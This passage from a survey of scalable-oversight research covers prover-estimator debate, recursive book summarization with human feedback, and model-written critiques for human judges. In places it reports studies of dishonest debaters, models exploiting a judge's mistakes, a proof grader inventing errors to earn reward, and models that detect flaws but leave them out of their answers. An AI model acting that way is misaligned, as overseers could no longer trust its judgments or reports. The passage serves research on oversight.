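The prover earns a reward when the estimator's new probabilities differ from its previous ones in the direction the prover predicted. In the last round, the person's verdict replaces the new probabilities.

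In the divisor example, the estimator can give each of the 88 steps a 1/88 chance of being wrong. If the prover cannot find the divisor either, it will almost certainly pick a correct step, where the estimate is off by only 1/88, so the prover gains almost nothing by lying.

How much an honest prover earns depends on the stability of its argument. Suppose each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$. The argument is $\rho$-stable if, however the errors are arranged,

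$$P(\text{the conclusion changes}) \le \rho\,\varepsilon.$$

Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with 60 studies of a drug, 40 of which find that it works. That majority disappears only if ten of the 40 are flawed. If ten chosen at random are flawed, each of the 40 has a 1/4 chance of being wrong and the conclusion is certain to fail, so $\rho$ is 4. In the list of 88 steps, one wrong step in a random place gives each step a 1/88 chance of being wrong, and the conclusion is again certain to fail, so $\rho$ is 88.

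For a debate of $d$ rounds after the opening estimate, they prove two things. An honest prover that can answer its own subclaims and has a stable argument earns at least $1/\rho^{d+1}$ on average, whatever the estimator does. And for every prover there is an estimator, needing only moderately more computation, that holds the prover's average reward to at most

$$\frac{P(\text{the prover answers correctly})}{\rho^{d+1}} + \eta,$$

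where $\eta$ is an error that more computation can shrink. A prover that lies on half the questions thus gets little more than half of what honesty would guarantee it.

The proof shows only that a suitable estimator exists. The procedure that constructs it needs the true answers, so nobody could run it. The bound on the estimator's size also includes the factor $2^{3q}$, where $q$ is the number of subclaims per step. This is 64 for two subclaims and over a billion for ten, so a long list has to go through many small splits. The definition of stability in the 2025 preprint led to an error in the main theorem, which a July 2026 version corrects.

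Stability is a demanding assumption. The estimator can defeat a sound 88-step proof by casting slight doubt on every step, so honest proofs of this kind lose along with the obfuscated ones. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because the protocol's protection against lies does not depend on stability. They suggest having software check mathematical subclaims instead. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) outlines how developers might argue that a model is safe. It also relies on a protocol of this kind and states the stability assumption.

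Barnes was impressed by the mathematics but unconvinced that it changed much. Commenting on Brown-Cohen and Irving's (2025) summary in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, she wrote that the protocol did not solve the examples in the original post. The problem for her had always been how to tell honest arguments from obfuscated ones, and a rule that rejects both does not solve it. Irving agreed with her broader assessment. No one knows how often real questions have stable arguments.

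A later result strengthens her objection. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) give a simpler protocol for the same stable problems. The opponent either shows that the prover's breakdown is too sensitive to small errors, and wins, or samples a subclaim to pursue. If the prover is lying, each sampled subclaim has at least a $1/\rho$ chance of being false. With 99 subclaims at each of three levels, there are 970,299 claims at the bottom, but with $\rho = 4$ a single debate has at least a 1 in 64 chance of reaching a false one. Honesty is the best strategy for both sides on every question, whereas the earlier theorem covered only averages. They also prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it uses human judgments only as answers to separate questions, with no knowledge of how people arrive at them. Long arguments in which every step must hold will therefore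 still take a lot of work to check unless a protocol drops that restriction.

Experiments have lagged behind the theory. Irving said in 2025 that studies since the original post had been too underpowered to detect obfuscation. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) call their work the first complete test of prover-estimator debate with trained models. They used language models of one billion parameters, very small by current standards, on questions about long passages, and larger commercial models judged the final claims. Training failed, with the estimator's accuracy staying around 60%, the prover's reward mostly negative, and subclaims drifting away from the claims they were supposed to support. Versions with three and eight billion parameters did no better.

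Guan and Hou blame a mismatch between the theory's incentives and what models learn in training, but models that cannot write relevant subclaims are a poor test of that explanation. They say that the result does not refute the protocol and that they did not test obfuscation. Google DeepMind's *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (August 2026) is more encouraging for debate in general. On mathematics problems with known answers, models trained by debating before a model judge exploited the judge's mistakes less than a model trained directly on the judge's scores. The open theoretical problems listed by AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, include how much computation the estimator needs and how to bring back counterarguments, which the prover-estimator protocol gave up.

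### What the experiments with people tested

The experiments of 2018 to 2020 addressed only one of the four conditions for full recursion, the one about informing a human judgment, and people stood in for the helper. Ought's experts wrote the subclaims and rebuttals, and human debaters made the arguments in the physics debates. Nobody trained a helper, used the judgments to train another model, or went on to a harder task. Guan and Hou did train models, but other models gave the verdicts. The early experiments tested the premise of recursive reward modeling, that people can judge a whole by judging its parts. The experiments with short arguments about film reviews found modest support for it, while the physics debates revealed a way for a dishonest expert to defeat it.

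## Summarizing whole books, 2021

In 2021 a team at OpenAI trained a language model to summarize entire novels, using feedback from people who had not read them. They checked each summary against shorter summaries that the model had already written. The project came closer than any earlier one to carrying out the 2018 proposal. Leike, who had moved to OpenAI, managed the team with Christiano. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang et al., 2021) describes the method as a form of recursive reward modeling, if the lower-level summaries are seen as helping people evaluate the higher-level ones.

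Book summaries came close to the kind of test task Leike had been looking for in 2019. They are hard to judge mainly because books are long. Most people can tell whether a summary is faithful if they have a day or two to read the novel first. At the end of the experiment, the researchers could therefore pay some people to read whole books and find out how well the method had worked. The experiment is less informative about work that people lack the knowledge to judge.

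### One book, level by level

The model belonged to the GPT-3 family and could take in 2,048 tokens at a time. A token is a word or part of a word, so this is roughly 1,500 words, while the books used for training averaged over 100,000. A simple program cut them up. If a text was short enough, the model summarized it directly. If not, the program split it into chunks of similar length, preferably at chapter breaks, and had the model summarize each one. It then joined the summaries and had the model summarize those, until a single summary was left. For an average book, the steps look like this (the number of summaries at level 2 is an estimate from the other figures):

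| Level | What the model reads | Longest summary allowed | Summaries per book |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A passage of about 600 tokens | 128 tokens | About 200 |
| 1 | 10 to 13 summaries from level 0 | 192 tokens | About 20 |
| 2 | Up to 8 summaries from level 1 | 384 tokens | About 3 |
| 3 | The summaries from level 2 | 384 tokens | 1 |

The model receives the book's original text only at level 0. The final summary is at most about 1/300 the length of the book. A few books needed a fourth round of joining.

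The researchers wrote the splitting rule by hand, much as Leike in 2019 had expected experts to specify how to break down an evaluation. The program chose the exact cutting points partly at random, and moving them changed the final summaries considerably.

A passage from the middle of a novel rarely makes sense alone, since a reader may not know who "she" is or why she is angry. So the model also received earlier summaries from the same part of the procedure, which Wu and colleagues call the previous context. For example, to summarize pages 5 and 6, it received the summaries of pages 1 to 4, followed by the text of the two pages. Including the earlier text itself worked less well because it used up too much of the model's 2,048-token context window.

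A single model wrote the summaries at every level. The researchers had first tried separate models for levels 0 and 1, but one model trained on both did better. Using one model was convenient because the task has the same form at every level, which is to turn a page or two of text into a paragraph. It also fits the 2018 proposal, which allowed the helper and the next agent to be copies of one model.

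### Training from the bottom up

The model first learned to imitate summaries written by hired labelers, a method called behavioral cloning. The labelers then compared pairs of the model's summaries, and the researchers used these choices to train it further with ordinary RLHF. Labelers considered coverage, accuracy and coherence. At the higher levels, they also considered whether a summary conveyed larger themes or merely listed events. The researchers told them to judge each summary given its length, so that a longer one would not win just by containing more.

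Since the lower levels supply the text for the upper ones, the researchers trained the lower levels first:

1. At first the model practiced only on the opening passages of each book, those that feed into the first level-1 summary.
2. Once these summaries looked reasonable, the researchers added the level-1 summary itself. They call this group of tasks the first subtree.
3. Finally, the model trained on tasks from the whole book, at every level.

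The researchers had no fixed test for moving on. They did so when the model seemed good enough, and they describe these decisions as ad hoc.

During reinforcement learning, each summary was scored as a separate episode, and no reward passed between levels. If a passage summary left out a ring that mattered 200 pages later, the model lost no reward at level 0 for the damage to the book's summary. An advantage of this separation was that the model could not earn reward for a lower-level summary by making the one above it look good to a labeler, so it had no direct incentive to write misleading lower-level summaries.

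The project also provided some data on the assumption that evaluation is easier than production. For a level-0 passage, labelers needed about 2.5 minutes to read the text, 4 minutes to write a summary and 1.5 minutes to compare two. They usually made three comparisons per reading, so each comparison took about a third of the six and a half minutes needed for a written summary. Once the model was reasonably good, it also learned more from comparisons than from written summaries. In a test on opening passages with a smaller model, 10,000 written summaries plus 10,000 comparisons gave clearly better results than 20,000 written summaries. The saving is useful but much smaller than the analogy with P and NP would suggest.

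### What splitting the book saved

Labelers took over 12 hours on average to read a full book and more than an hour to summarize it. This is over 50 times as long as a single task in the split-up version. Wu and colleagues had enough labeling time for about 100,000 written summaries and comparisons. The same time would have been enough to summarize at most 2,000 distinct books. Study guides on the internet were no substitute, because existing collections typically covered only a few hundred well-known titles.

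The comparison is somewhat unfair to whole-book reading because the estimate leaves out that a person who has finished a novel could judge a dozen of the model's summaries in an afternoon. Such a reader could also write several summaries, but when Wu and colleagues asked labelers to do this, they found it hard to get distinct ones. Even so, a training method that needs many different books would have had trouble paying labelers to read for 12 hours before starting work on each one.

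Training on whole books would also have been harder for the model, because it would have had to identify the parts of a very long text that a good summary drew on. The researchers did not test this and say only that simple methods would probably have failed.

### The verdict of people who had read the books

For the final evaluation, the researchers took the 40 most popular books of 2020 on Goodreads. Two labelers read each book and wrote a summary of it. They then rated the model's summaries, and each other's, from 1 to 7. Each reading took 12 hours, so the labelers spent nearly a thousand hours on reading alone.

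The books had to be new because GPT-3's training data included many older ones. The largest GPT-3 model matched or beat the best published results on nearly every measure of a question-answering test about books and film scripts, even without the text or a summary. When the researchers gave the summarizer a Harry Potter book with many of the names changed, its summary still used the original name Voldemort.

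The researchers tested models with 6 billion and 175 billion parameters. Over 5% of the best large model's summaries received a 6, and over 15% received a 5. OpenAI's *Summarizing books with human feedback* (2021) puts the average human-written summary at about 6, and the model's average was well below that. Compared with imitation alone, reinforcement learning improved the large model substantially and the small one less.

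Labelers complained most often that the model confused characters. In the human summary of one novel, *In an Instant*, a girl named Finn dies in a car crash and her best friend Mo investigates it. One model summary said that Mo died in the crash, but later described her at a wedding, noticing that her mother was standing alone. It received a 2. Some summaries also left out the point of the book, and one summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* never mentioned his presidency. The model tended to dwell on earlier material and had trouble with flashbacks. Only six of the 40 books were nonfiction, but they had the best average rating and made up four of the top five.

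### Errors on the way up

Whole-book summaries received significantly lower ratings than summaries from any single task in the procedure. Wu and colleagues attribute this to accumulated errors, which Leike and colleagues had worried about in 2018, since the final summary reflects the mistakes of every level below it. But labelers rated the separate tasks against the text the model had just read, while the final judges knew the book. The gap therefore also includes mistakes that the earlier labelers had no way to see.

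In a passage from *Pride and Prejudice*, somebody asks for the heroine's hand. The rest of the chapter makes clear that he wants to dance with her, but the model saw only the passage and wrote that he had asked for "her hand in marriage". The previous context was supposed to prevent such mistakes, but it can contain only earlier material that the summaries kept. Wu and colleagues give other examples where splitting the book may itself be the problem. In a mystery, a detail may look trivial until the last chapter. Resentment between two characters may build up through hints too small for any chapter summary to include. Ought's judges had a similar difficulty with film reviews whose meaning was spread over many sentences.

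Another problem is that the model writes different summaries after each round of training, so the upper levels receive input unlike the input they were trained on. Wu and colleagues call this auto-induced distributional shift and expected it to be worst late in the book and high in the tree. They did not measure it systematically, but they found that more training on passages usually led to better-rated summaries at level 1, so improving the helper could benefit the next level more than might be expected.

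The most important result for recursive reward modeling is that training on the upper levels, the part that made the project recursive, brought no clear benefit. A model trained only on the first subtree, which contains one joining task and the passages below it, did about as well on full books as models trained on the whole tree. On an existing benchmark of book summaries, it scored slightly higher on a measure of shared wording and slightly lower on a measure of similar meaning. This can also be read as good news, because the skill carried over to levels on which people had given no feedback.

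The last 175-billion-parameter model trained on the full tree was even noticeably worse than the one before it. The researchers consider several explanations:

- **Too little tuning.** Computing costs kept them from trying many training settings for the large models.
- **Bad input for the labelers.** Summaries got worse toward the top of the tree, and labelers agreed with each other less when the text in front of them was less coherent.
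- **The wrong mix of tasks.** About 90% of the summaries in a book are at level 0, but only about a third of the practice tasks in full-tree reinforcement learning were. The best full-tree model did get worse at the lower levels while improving at the higher ones. The last model, however, had lower ratings at every level.

None of this explains well why more training data would do harm. The reward model and the imitation-trained model had not become much worse on the lower-level tasks, and the researchers could not rule out a programming bug or bad luck in a single run. The failure is therefore weak evidence against recursion itself. The finding about labelers is more informative. It shows that a poor helper can make human judgments less consistent, which gives the next level's reward model noisier training data.

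### Summaries in place of the book

Labelers who judged summaries at level 1 or above saw the lower-level summaries, not the book, and were told to consider only whether the new summary was a good account of that text. If a lower-level summary wrongly said that a man had proposed to the heroine, a higher-level summary that repeated this counted as accurate. The model sometimes used information from its original training, so it could have correctly written that the man only asked for a dance. A labeler who followed the instructions would have marked that as a mistake.

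The person judging the fantasy novel in the 2018 example could still read the manuscripts, whereas in the book project the helper's summaries replaced the material the labeler was supposed to check. Labelers could notice that a summary was confusing or contradicted itself, but they could not find out whether it was accurate.

Wu and colleagues discuss this in an appendix and say they would have preferred labelers to judge each summary against the whole stretch of the book it covers. Labelers would have used the lower-level summaries to help them, and could have checked the original text when something looked wrong. The reward model for the final summary would then have learned how well it summarized the book. The researchers thought this might have reduced the accumulation of errors, especially if the model could also answer questions about the text.

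The researchers gave three reasons for choosing the simpler version. The available models could read only a short text at a time, the software would have become more complicated, and labelers would have had a somewhat harder job. The short reading limit was probably the most serious obstacle, because it also applied to the reward model. Suppose a labeler looks up the passage in *Pride and Prejudice* and rejects the summary that mentions the marriage proposal. A reward model given only the lower-level summaries, which also mention a proposal, cannot identify the error.

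A small experiment suggests how useful a question-answering model might have been. The researchers added a question to the instructions at every step of the procedure, so that the model looked for an answer as it summarized the book. By their own count, the results answered 29 of 100 questions correctly, while the ordinary summaries contained the answer to only 10. But they had to run the whole procedure again for every question, which took a lot of computation.

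People could also have used the tree to check claims. OpenAI's post lists as an advantage that a reader can trace an event in the final summary back to where it happens in the book, but labelers did not do this when they compared summaries for training. The post says that chapter summaries save labelers time compared with reading the source text. This is true, but part of the saving came from not checking claims against that text.

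The project did most of what the proposal's four conditions for full recursion required. Human feedback trained the helper model, and judgments based on its summaries trained it again, on longer and longer stretches of the book. It is less clear whether the summaries helped people judge, since people had nothing to compare them with. It is also debatable whether the task became harder from one level to the next. The model's summaries covered more of the book, but the labeler still read a page or two and compared some short paragraphs.

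### Models that read the whole book

Wu and colleagues did not train a model to summarize a whole book at once, partly because it would have needed a very large context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. Context windows have since grown from thousands of tokens to millions, and many models can now take in a whole novel without splitting it into 200 passages. Researchers still split books that are too long for the model they use, as in *BookAsSumQA* (2025), which tests small models such as Llama 3.1 8B. People still need as long to read a book before judging its summary as they did in 2021.

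*FABLES* (Kim, Chang et al., 2024) avoided the reading time by hiring people who had already read a new novel for pleasure. The 14 readers checked 3,158 separate claims from 130 summaries of 26 books. They earned $200 per book, and each book still took them about 11 hours. The models still produced summaries by joining smaller ones, but two of the models used pieces of text so long that many books fit into one or two.

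| Model | Tokens per piece | Claims faithful to the book | Summaries criticized for omissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 180,000 | 91% | 52% |
| GPT-4 | 2,048 | 78% | 65% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 100,000 | 78% | 81% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2,048 | 72% | 85% |
| Mixtral | 2,048 | 69% | 65% |

Claude 3 Opus read the longest pieces and made the fewest mistakes, but it was newer than most of the other models. GPT-4 Turbo read pieces almost 50 times as long as GPT-4 did and was no more faithful. The models that read long pieces made fewer mistakes about the order of events. But readers complained that at least a fifth of the summaries by Claude 3 Opus put too much weight on the end of the book, whereas the 2021 model had favored the beginning.

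These models are now old, but the problem of emphasis has persisted. In *Attention Flows*, Hicke, Hamilton and colleagues (2026) gave 150 complete novels to nine models, including GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They used another model to match each sentence of the summaries, and of plot summaries from Wikipedia, to the chapters it described, which introduced some errors. The models gave more space to the ends of the books than the human writers did. The study measured only what the summaries focused on, not whether they were accurate. The novels are old and in the public domain, so they were probably also in the models' training data.

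It is hard to tell how much a model relies on the text it is given when the book is famous. *Large Language Models and Book Summarization* (2026) compares summaries of 25 well-known books that models wrote from the full text with ones they wrote from memory. The summaries from the text were usually better, but for *Hamlet*, *Ulysses* and a few others, the ones from memory were often better. Other models judged the summaries, and they may favor their own writing.

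Researchers who still join smaller summaries have found that it helps to bring back the source. In *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization*, Ou and Lapata (2025) gave the model passages from the original along with the lower-level summaries it was joining. Wu and colleagues had wanted something similar for their labelers, but here the model uses the passages to write, and no person uses them to judge. Ou and Lapata checked the claims in several summaries of one novel by hand. With the added passages, 73% of the claims were correct, compared with 59% for plain joining and 60% for a model that read as much of the book as would fit. When the passages replaced the lower-level summaries, the figure fell to 49%, apparently because the model got lost in details.

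One novel is a small sample, and Ou and Lapata explain that hiring people to read more would have been too expensive. Having a model check the claims would save money. Kim and colleagues tried this with 723 claims, 69 of which their readers had judged false. They scored the models by F1, which combines the share of false claims a model catches with the share of the claims it flags that are false, and has a maximum of 1. Claude 3 Opus, given the whole book, did best at 0.58. GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.39 with the whole book and 0.26 with only the quotations that the human readers had picked out as evidence. Those readers often said that no quotation could settle a claim about a theme or a writing style, because the evidence was the entire book.

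Later benchmarks test this kind of checking more directly. For *One Thousand and One Pairs* (2024), readers of recent novels wrote pairs of similar claims, one true and one false, and models judged them with the full book available. *LongNovel* (2026) tests whether models can find errors in summaries of fiction up to 100,000 tokens long, and describes the task as still challenging for commercial models such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. However, many of the errors were inserted deliberately using models, and others came from older summarizers such as GPT-4o, so the benchmark may not show how well a current model would find mistakes in another current model's summary.

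## Models that write critiques for human judges, 2022

The labelers in the book project had no help finding errors in a summary. In 2022 a team at OpenAI, which again included Leike and Wu, trained a model to help by writing critiques, short comments that each name a specific flaw. People read these alongside the summary and the original text.

The approach relies on flaws being easier to confirm than to find, and it works only if the model both finds the flaws and describes them. Saunders and colleagues tested how much the critiques helped human judges and tried to measure how many flaws the model detected but did not describe.

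### One model for five tasks

The texts were short stories, Wikipedia pages and web articles, and each summary covered one aspect of a text. In one story, the narrator admires a quiet king who gives no orders and does all the work himself. The closing words reveal that he is Steve, the player's character in the video game Minecraft. The question is what the story's setting is, and the model learned five tasks around such questions:

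1. **Answer the question.** The example answer places the story in a medieval kingdom.
2. **Say whether an answer has a flaw.** This one does.
3. **Write a critique.** "The answer should mention that the setting is a video game."
4. **Say whether a critique is valid and helpful.** This one is.
5. **Refine the answer.** The new version places the story in a medieval kingdom in Minecraft.

The team trained a single model on all five tasks, expecting that as a critic it would recognize any mistake it could recognize while answering.

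All of this training taught the model to imitate labelers, who wrote answers, critiques and refinements and gave the yes-or-no judgments. The labelers worked in rounds, first writing answers, then criticizing the model's answers, and finally judging the model's critiques. The training data for these summaries included about 15,000 critiques and 42,000 judgments of critiques. Training used no reward model or reinforcement learning, so the model was unlikely to write a critique that no labeler would have written. OpenAI later used RLHF to train critics of code.

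For the yes-or-no tasks, the researchers did not need the model to commit itself. They computed a score from the probabilities it gave to the two words:

$$\text{score} = \frac{P(\text{Yes})}{P(\text{Yes}) + P(\text{No})}.$$

An answer with a high score on the second task probably has a flaw, and a critique with a high score on the fourth is probably helpful.

### Eight critiques next to the text

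To test whether critiques help, Saunders and colleagues chose passages of 2,048 to 3,840 tokens, longer than those in the training data. Each question had three answers. The model wrote one, and a person wrote the other two, one honest and one with a serious flaw meant to be hard to spot. Labelers criticized each answer with or without help, and each of these six conditions went to a different person who had not seen the text before.

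Participants had to write as many different critiques of the answer as they could. Those with help also saw up to eight critiques from the model, sorted by helpfulness score. They could adopt a critique with a click and then edit it, but they edited only 15% of those they adopted.

| | Without help | With help |
|---|---|---|
| Model answers that labelers criticized | 54% | 78% |
| Average rating of model answers, out of 7 | 5.6 | 4.9 |
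| Planted flaws found | 27% | 45% |
| Share of critiques that were valid | 73% | 71% |
| Valid critiques per answer | 0.62 | 0.96 |

The last three rows come from the check with planted flaws. Overall, labelers who saw critiques found about 50% more flaws in roughly the same time. In an earlier trial, they found 0.74 flaws per answer on their own, 1.06 with four critiques and 1.31 with eight, and took about six minutes in each case.

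Most of the additional flaws were minor, but labelers also found more major and critical ones. The largest increase was in things the summary had left out. Some critiques were very petty. For one summary of Mike Pompeo's views on human rights, the model produced five different critiques, all about the spelling of "principals". People rated the model's critiques as helpful considerably less often than critiques written by other people.

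These labelers could have found the flaws themselves by reading more carefully. The model had learned from the same pool of people, and Saunders and colleagues describe its help as making labelers more careful at a task they already understood. Judging a summary took them at most ten minutes. The experiment therefore concerns the effort of checking work, and offers little evidence about work that people lack the knowledge to judge.

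### Why the researchers planted flaws

A higher number of critiques does not prove that people judge better. Someone who sees eight plausible complaints may accept a few that are wrong, and these raise the count as much as correct ones would. Rechecking the answer does not settle which complaints are right, because the checkers can make the same mistake.

The deliberately misleading answers offer a way to test whether labelers simply accepted whatever the model wrote. Their writers had recorded the flaw in each answer in advance. They checked whether the labelers had found that flaw and judged whether each of the labelers' other critiques was valid. If labelers had simply accepted the model's critiques, the share of valid critiques should have fallen noticeably, but it stayed almost the same.

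One misleading answer described the duties of Azerbaijan's Ministry of Internal Affairs. Its writer had changed a reference to the police service so that the answer said the ministry prevented crimes by judges. The labeler without help complained only about missing duties, while the labeler with help adopted a model critique that pointed out the error about judges. In another case, the misleading answer said soldiers took away a girl's mother, when they had taken her father. Both labelers noticed. The one with help called the error critical but still rated the summary 7 out of 7, so labelers who find a flaw may not lower their rating.

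The rise from 27% to 45% is an increase of two thirds, although the paper's summary gives it as 50%. Each figure has a standard error of about five percentage points. If the two are independent, the difference is about two and a half times its standard error, so chance is an unlikely explanation, but the size of the effect remains uncertain. Even with help, labelers missed more than half of the planted flaws.

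Planted flaws may also differ from natural ones. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) compared the two in code for computer chips. Twelve language models reviewed 42 designs, each with a real bug from a code-writing model and with a bug that a program had inserted by changing one operator. The reviewers missed the real bug in 28 of 504 reviews and the inserted bug in only 9 of 504, possibly because a real bug sits in code that a model generated to look right. The labelers of 2022 tried to hide the flaws they planted, so their test was probably harder than one with automatically inserted bugs, but nobody knows whether it was as hard as finding the model's own errors.

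For more difficult subjects, planting flaws takes experts. For *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) had specialists, most of them with doctorates, revise wrong solutions to advanced science questions until the solutions might fool a non-expert with internet access. The specialists also marked the step with the first error. The correct answer can also be hard to establish. In another part of the collection, two clinicians from a larger group answered each of 319 medical questions, spending a median of 29 minutes per question. On 97 questions neither clinician chose the official answer, and Recchia and colleagues set those questions aside as unreliable.

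### Better judgments, but no new summarizer

Saunders and colleagues saw their experiment as a test of whether two-step recursive reward modeling was worth attempting. The first step produced a model that helped people notice more flaws. In the second, they would have trained a summarizer on the judgments people made with that help. They left this for future work, along with using critics to help train other critics.

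The project therefore met the first two of the four conditions for full recursion. The helper learned from human work, if one counts imitation as well as RLHF, and its help informed human judgments. Unlike the labelers in the book project, these labelers could check everything against the source, but their judgments did not train another model, so there was no further round.

Reward models usually learn from comparisons, so the team first planned to help people compare two answers. They tested whether help made one person more accurate, using the pooled verdict of five people without help as the correct answer. Critiques written by people improved accuracy significantly, but the improvement from model-written critiques was small and could have been noise. Getting a clear result would have taken far more labeling, so the team switched to counting flaws.

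The measure may have contributed to the difficulty. If all five people overlook the same flaw, a labeler who spots it with the model's help counts as wrong. Planting flaws avoids this problem, but it does not test whether help would improve people's choices between two ordinary answers, which is what RLHF would have needed.

### Critiques for the model instead of the person

In the last of the five tasks, a model uses a critique to rewrite its own answer. Saunders and colleagues tested whether the critique helps by comparing this with asking the model directly for a better answer. With large models, critiques led to better rewrites, but only when the model first chose the most helpful of several critiques. Small models gained almost nothing either way.

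Choosing among critiques takes additional computation, which could instead go into writing more answers. When the researchers had the model produce eight rewrites without any critique and kept the one with the lowest flaw score, the results were at least as good, so it is unclear whether the content of the critiques justified the extra computation.

Later projects made such rewriting the purpose of the critic. In *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a critic comments on a program, another model revises it, and the researchers run the new version to see whether it works. *Critique-RL* (2025) reports gains even when a 7-billion-parameter critic advised a 72-billion-parameter model, though the gains were smaller than with weaker models.

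This works without human judges because a program's tests or a known answer can show whether a revision succeeded. In recursive reward modeling, the critique has to convince a person, and a critique that helps a model revise its answer may not do that. A vague hint may be enough for the model to solve the problem on another attempt without showing a person what was wrong.

### Detecting a flaw and describing it

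The most influential idea in the 2022 work concerns flaws that the helper detects but leaves out of its critiques. Saunders and colleagues compared three abilities of the same model: generating answers (G), discriminating between better and worse ones (D), and critiquing them (C). These produce different kinds of output, so the researchers turned each into a way of choosing an answer:

- **G:** The model writes one answer, and that is the choice.
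- **D:** The model writes two answers and keeps the one with the lower flaw score.
- **C:** The model writes two answers and a critique of each. A person rates how valid and how serious each critique is, and the answer with the less serious critique wins.

People can then compare the chosen answer with an ordinary one. Take one of the two answers at random as the ordinary one. Half of the time it is also the chosen one, which counts as a tie, or half a win. If the method picks the better answer with probability $p$, it wins with probability

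$$\frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\,p = \frac{1}{4} + \frac{p}{2}.$$

A random choice scores 50%, the same as G, and a perfect one scores 75%. Suppose the flaw score picks the better answer 80% of the time and the critiques do so 70% of the time. D then scores 65% and C scores 60%. The generator-discriminator gap is 15 points, the generator-critique gap is 10, and the critique-discriminator gap is the remaining 5. (These numbers are invented.)

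On the summaries, both D and C did better than G, so the model could improve on its own answers either way. But D did better than C, and the difference did not shrink as models got larger. Larger models wrote better critiques of their own answers, even though these answers were harder to criticize, but their flaw scores improved as well. OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) concludes that models know about some problems they "can't or don't articulate."

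The researchers also tried tasks where a program could check everything. The gap appeared in a logic puzzle, where the model must assign true or false to each variable so that every condition in a list holds. A critique names a condition that fails. Critiques did better than the flaw score on addition problems and reading comprehension. This may be partly because the checker confirms the critic's correct guesses but doesn't help the flaw score. For example, if a model gives 1,505,629 as the sum of 505,579 and 900,050, the critic can guess that the second digit should be 4, and the checker confirms it.

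That makes the gap on the summaries more notable, since people checked the critiques there too. They chose better when shown eight critiques per answer instead of one, but apparently still did worse than the flaw score. The misleading answers gave a similar result without relying on human quality ratings. The model's flaw score distinguished them from the honest answers better than the helpfulness score of its best critique did, however many critiques it chose from.

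But a model can accurately score an answer as flawed without having found a flaw. Saunders and colleagues point out that it might recognize a labeler's writing style and have learned that this person's answers tend to be poor. In that case, it would have no hidden critique to bring out. The model had also learned to write critiques only by imitation, so the gap between its scores and its critiques could partly reflect the training method.

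The gap limits what a helper can contribute to recursive reward modeling, whatever its cause. Suppose a helper gives the file-opening program a high flaw score but comments only on its variable names. The rater sees nothing serious and approves the program, so training does not penalize the flaw. Showing the rater the score might prevent this, but a rater who rejects programs because of their scores is deferring to the helper and cannot tell when it is wrong.

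Relying on the score also has a more basic weakness, which is that a score learned from human judgments cannot correct them. If no labeler knows about a certain kind of security hole, the model will learn from their labels that programs with the hole are fine. A critic might still describe the hole in a way that people can test, which would let them correct their judgments.

### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

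Newer studies of this gap mostly test whether a model that gives the right verdict also gives the right reason. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) split people's explanations for preferring one answer over another into separate reasons. They then had 19 models choose between the same answers and list their reasons. The best models matched only about 40% of the human reasons.

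In one example, a user wanted advertisements of up to 100 characters. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini both chose the set that people had preferred. o3 pointed out that the other set broke the limit and left out the product's name. o3-mini cited the winning set's emoji and the mention of the limit in its heading, which matched none of the four human reasons. The 40% should not be read as the share of flaws that models notice, because models could list only five reasons while people sometimes gave seven, and a valid reason that no person had written down did not count.

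It is easier to tell which reason is correct when the flaw is a bug. Mahmud's reviewers flagged 1,309 buggy chip designs and named the real defect in 94% of them. Llama 3.3 70B, an older model, flagged 74% of the buggy designs but correctly explained only 41% of them. It also rejected 41% of the correct designs, so many of its unexplained successes were probably luck. The 2022 method is better protected against this, because rejecting everything doesn't help a model choose between two answers. When the strongest reviewers flagged a buggy design, they almost always named the real defect, which suggests that the gap can become small when a flaw is specific and testable.

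The order of verdict and explanation also matters. When Mahmud asked for the verdict first, models sometimes approved a design and then explained why it was wrong. When the prompt asked for the explanation first and included an instruction to trace the logic, three weaker models improved by 11 to 16 percentage points. The 2022 model also had to give a verdict on whether an answer had a flaw before it wrote the critique, so its flaw score came without any written reasoning. Letting it reason first might have changed both sides of the comparison.

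Training a model only on its verdicts can make its reasons worse. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) describes how a model that grades mathematical proofs can earn full reward for the right grade while inventing errors. Its developers added a second model to check whether the errors exist. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) likewise counts an error only if it matches one that experts marked. Wang and colleagues found that a model's match with human reasons declined when they rewarded only its choice, but rose to 37% when they rewarded its reasons as well.

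Models sometimes leave out a problem because nobody asked about it. In *Don't Take the Premise for Granted* (2025), models pointed out false assumptions in a question much more often when told to check for errors. For *MMPCBench*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models questions with contradictory or missing information, often in an accompanying image. The models mentioned the problem only about a third of the time, and reasoning models often identified it in their reasoning but left it out of the answer. Better instructions could prevent some of these omissions, but a lack of instructions would not explain the 2022 gap, since that model was always asked for a critique.

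Models also appear to correct some errors without writing the correction down. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) inserted mistakes such as 3 + 4 = 6 into the reasoning of several small models. On school mathematics problems, versions of DeepSeek-R1 carried the mistake to the end of their reasoning and still gave the correct final answer in 55% to 78% of cases. They explicitly corrected it in fewer than 6% of cases. Phan and colleagues also found a pattern in the models' internal activity that accompanied these silent corrections, and strengthening it made the models better at finding errors.

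In runs without inserted mistakes, however, the models reached a correct answer through wrong reasoning in at most 1.9% of cases. When they made their own mistakes, they usually did not correct them. A helper built on the same model as the system it checks may have the same problem. *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1 scored 36% lower when it critiqued its own reasoning than when it critiqued other models' reasoning.

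## CriticGPT and the review of model-written code, 2024

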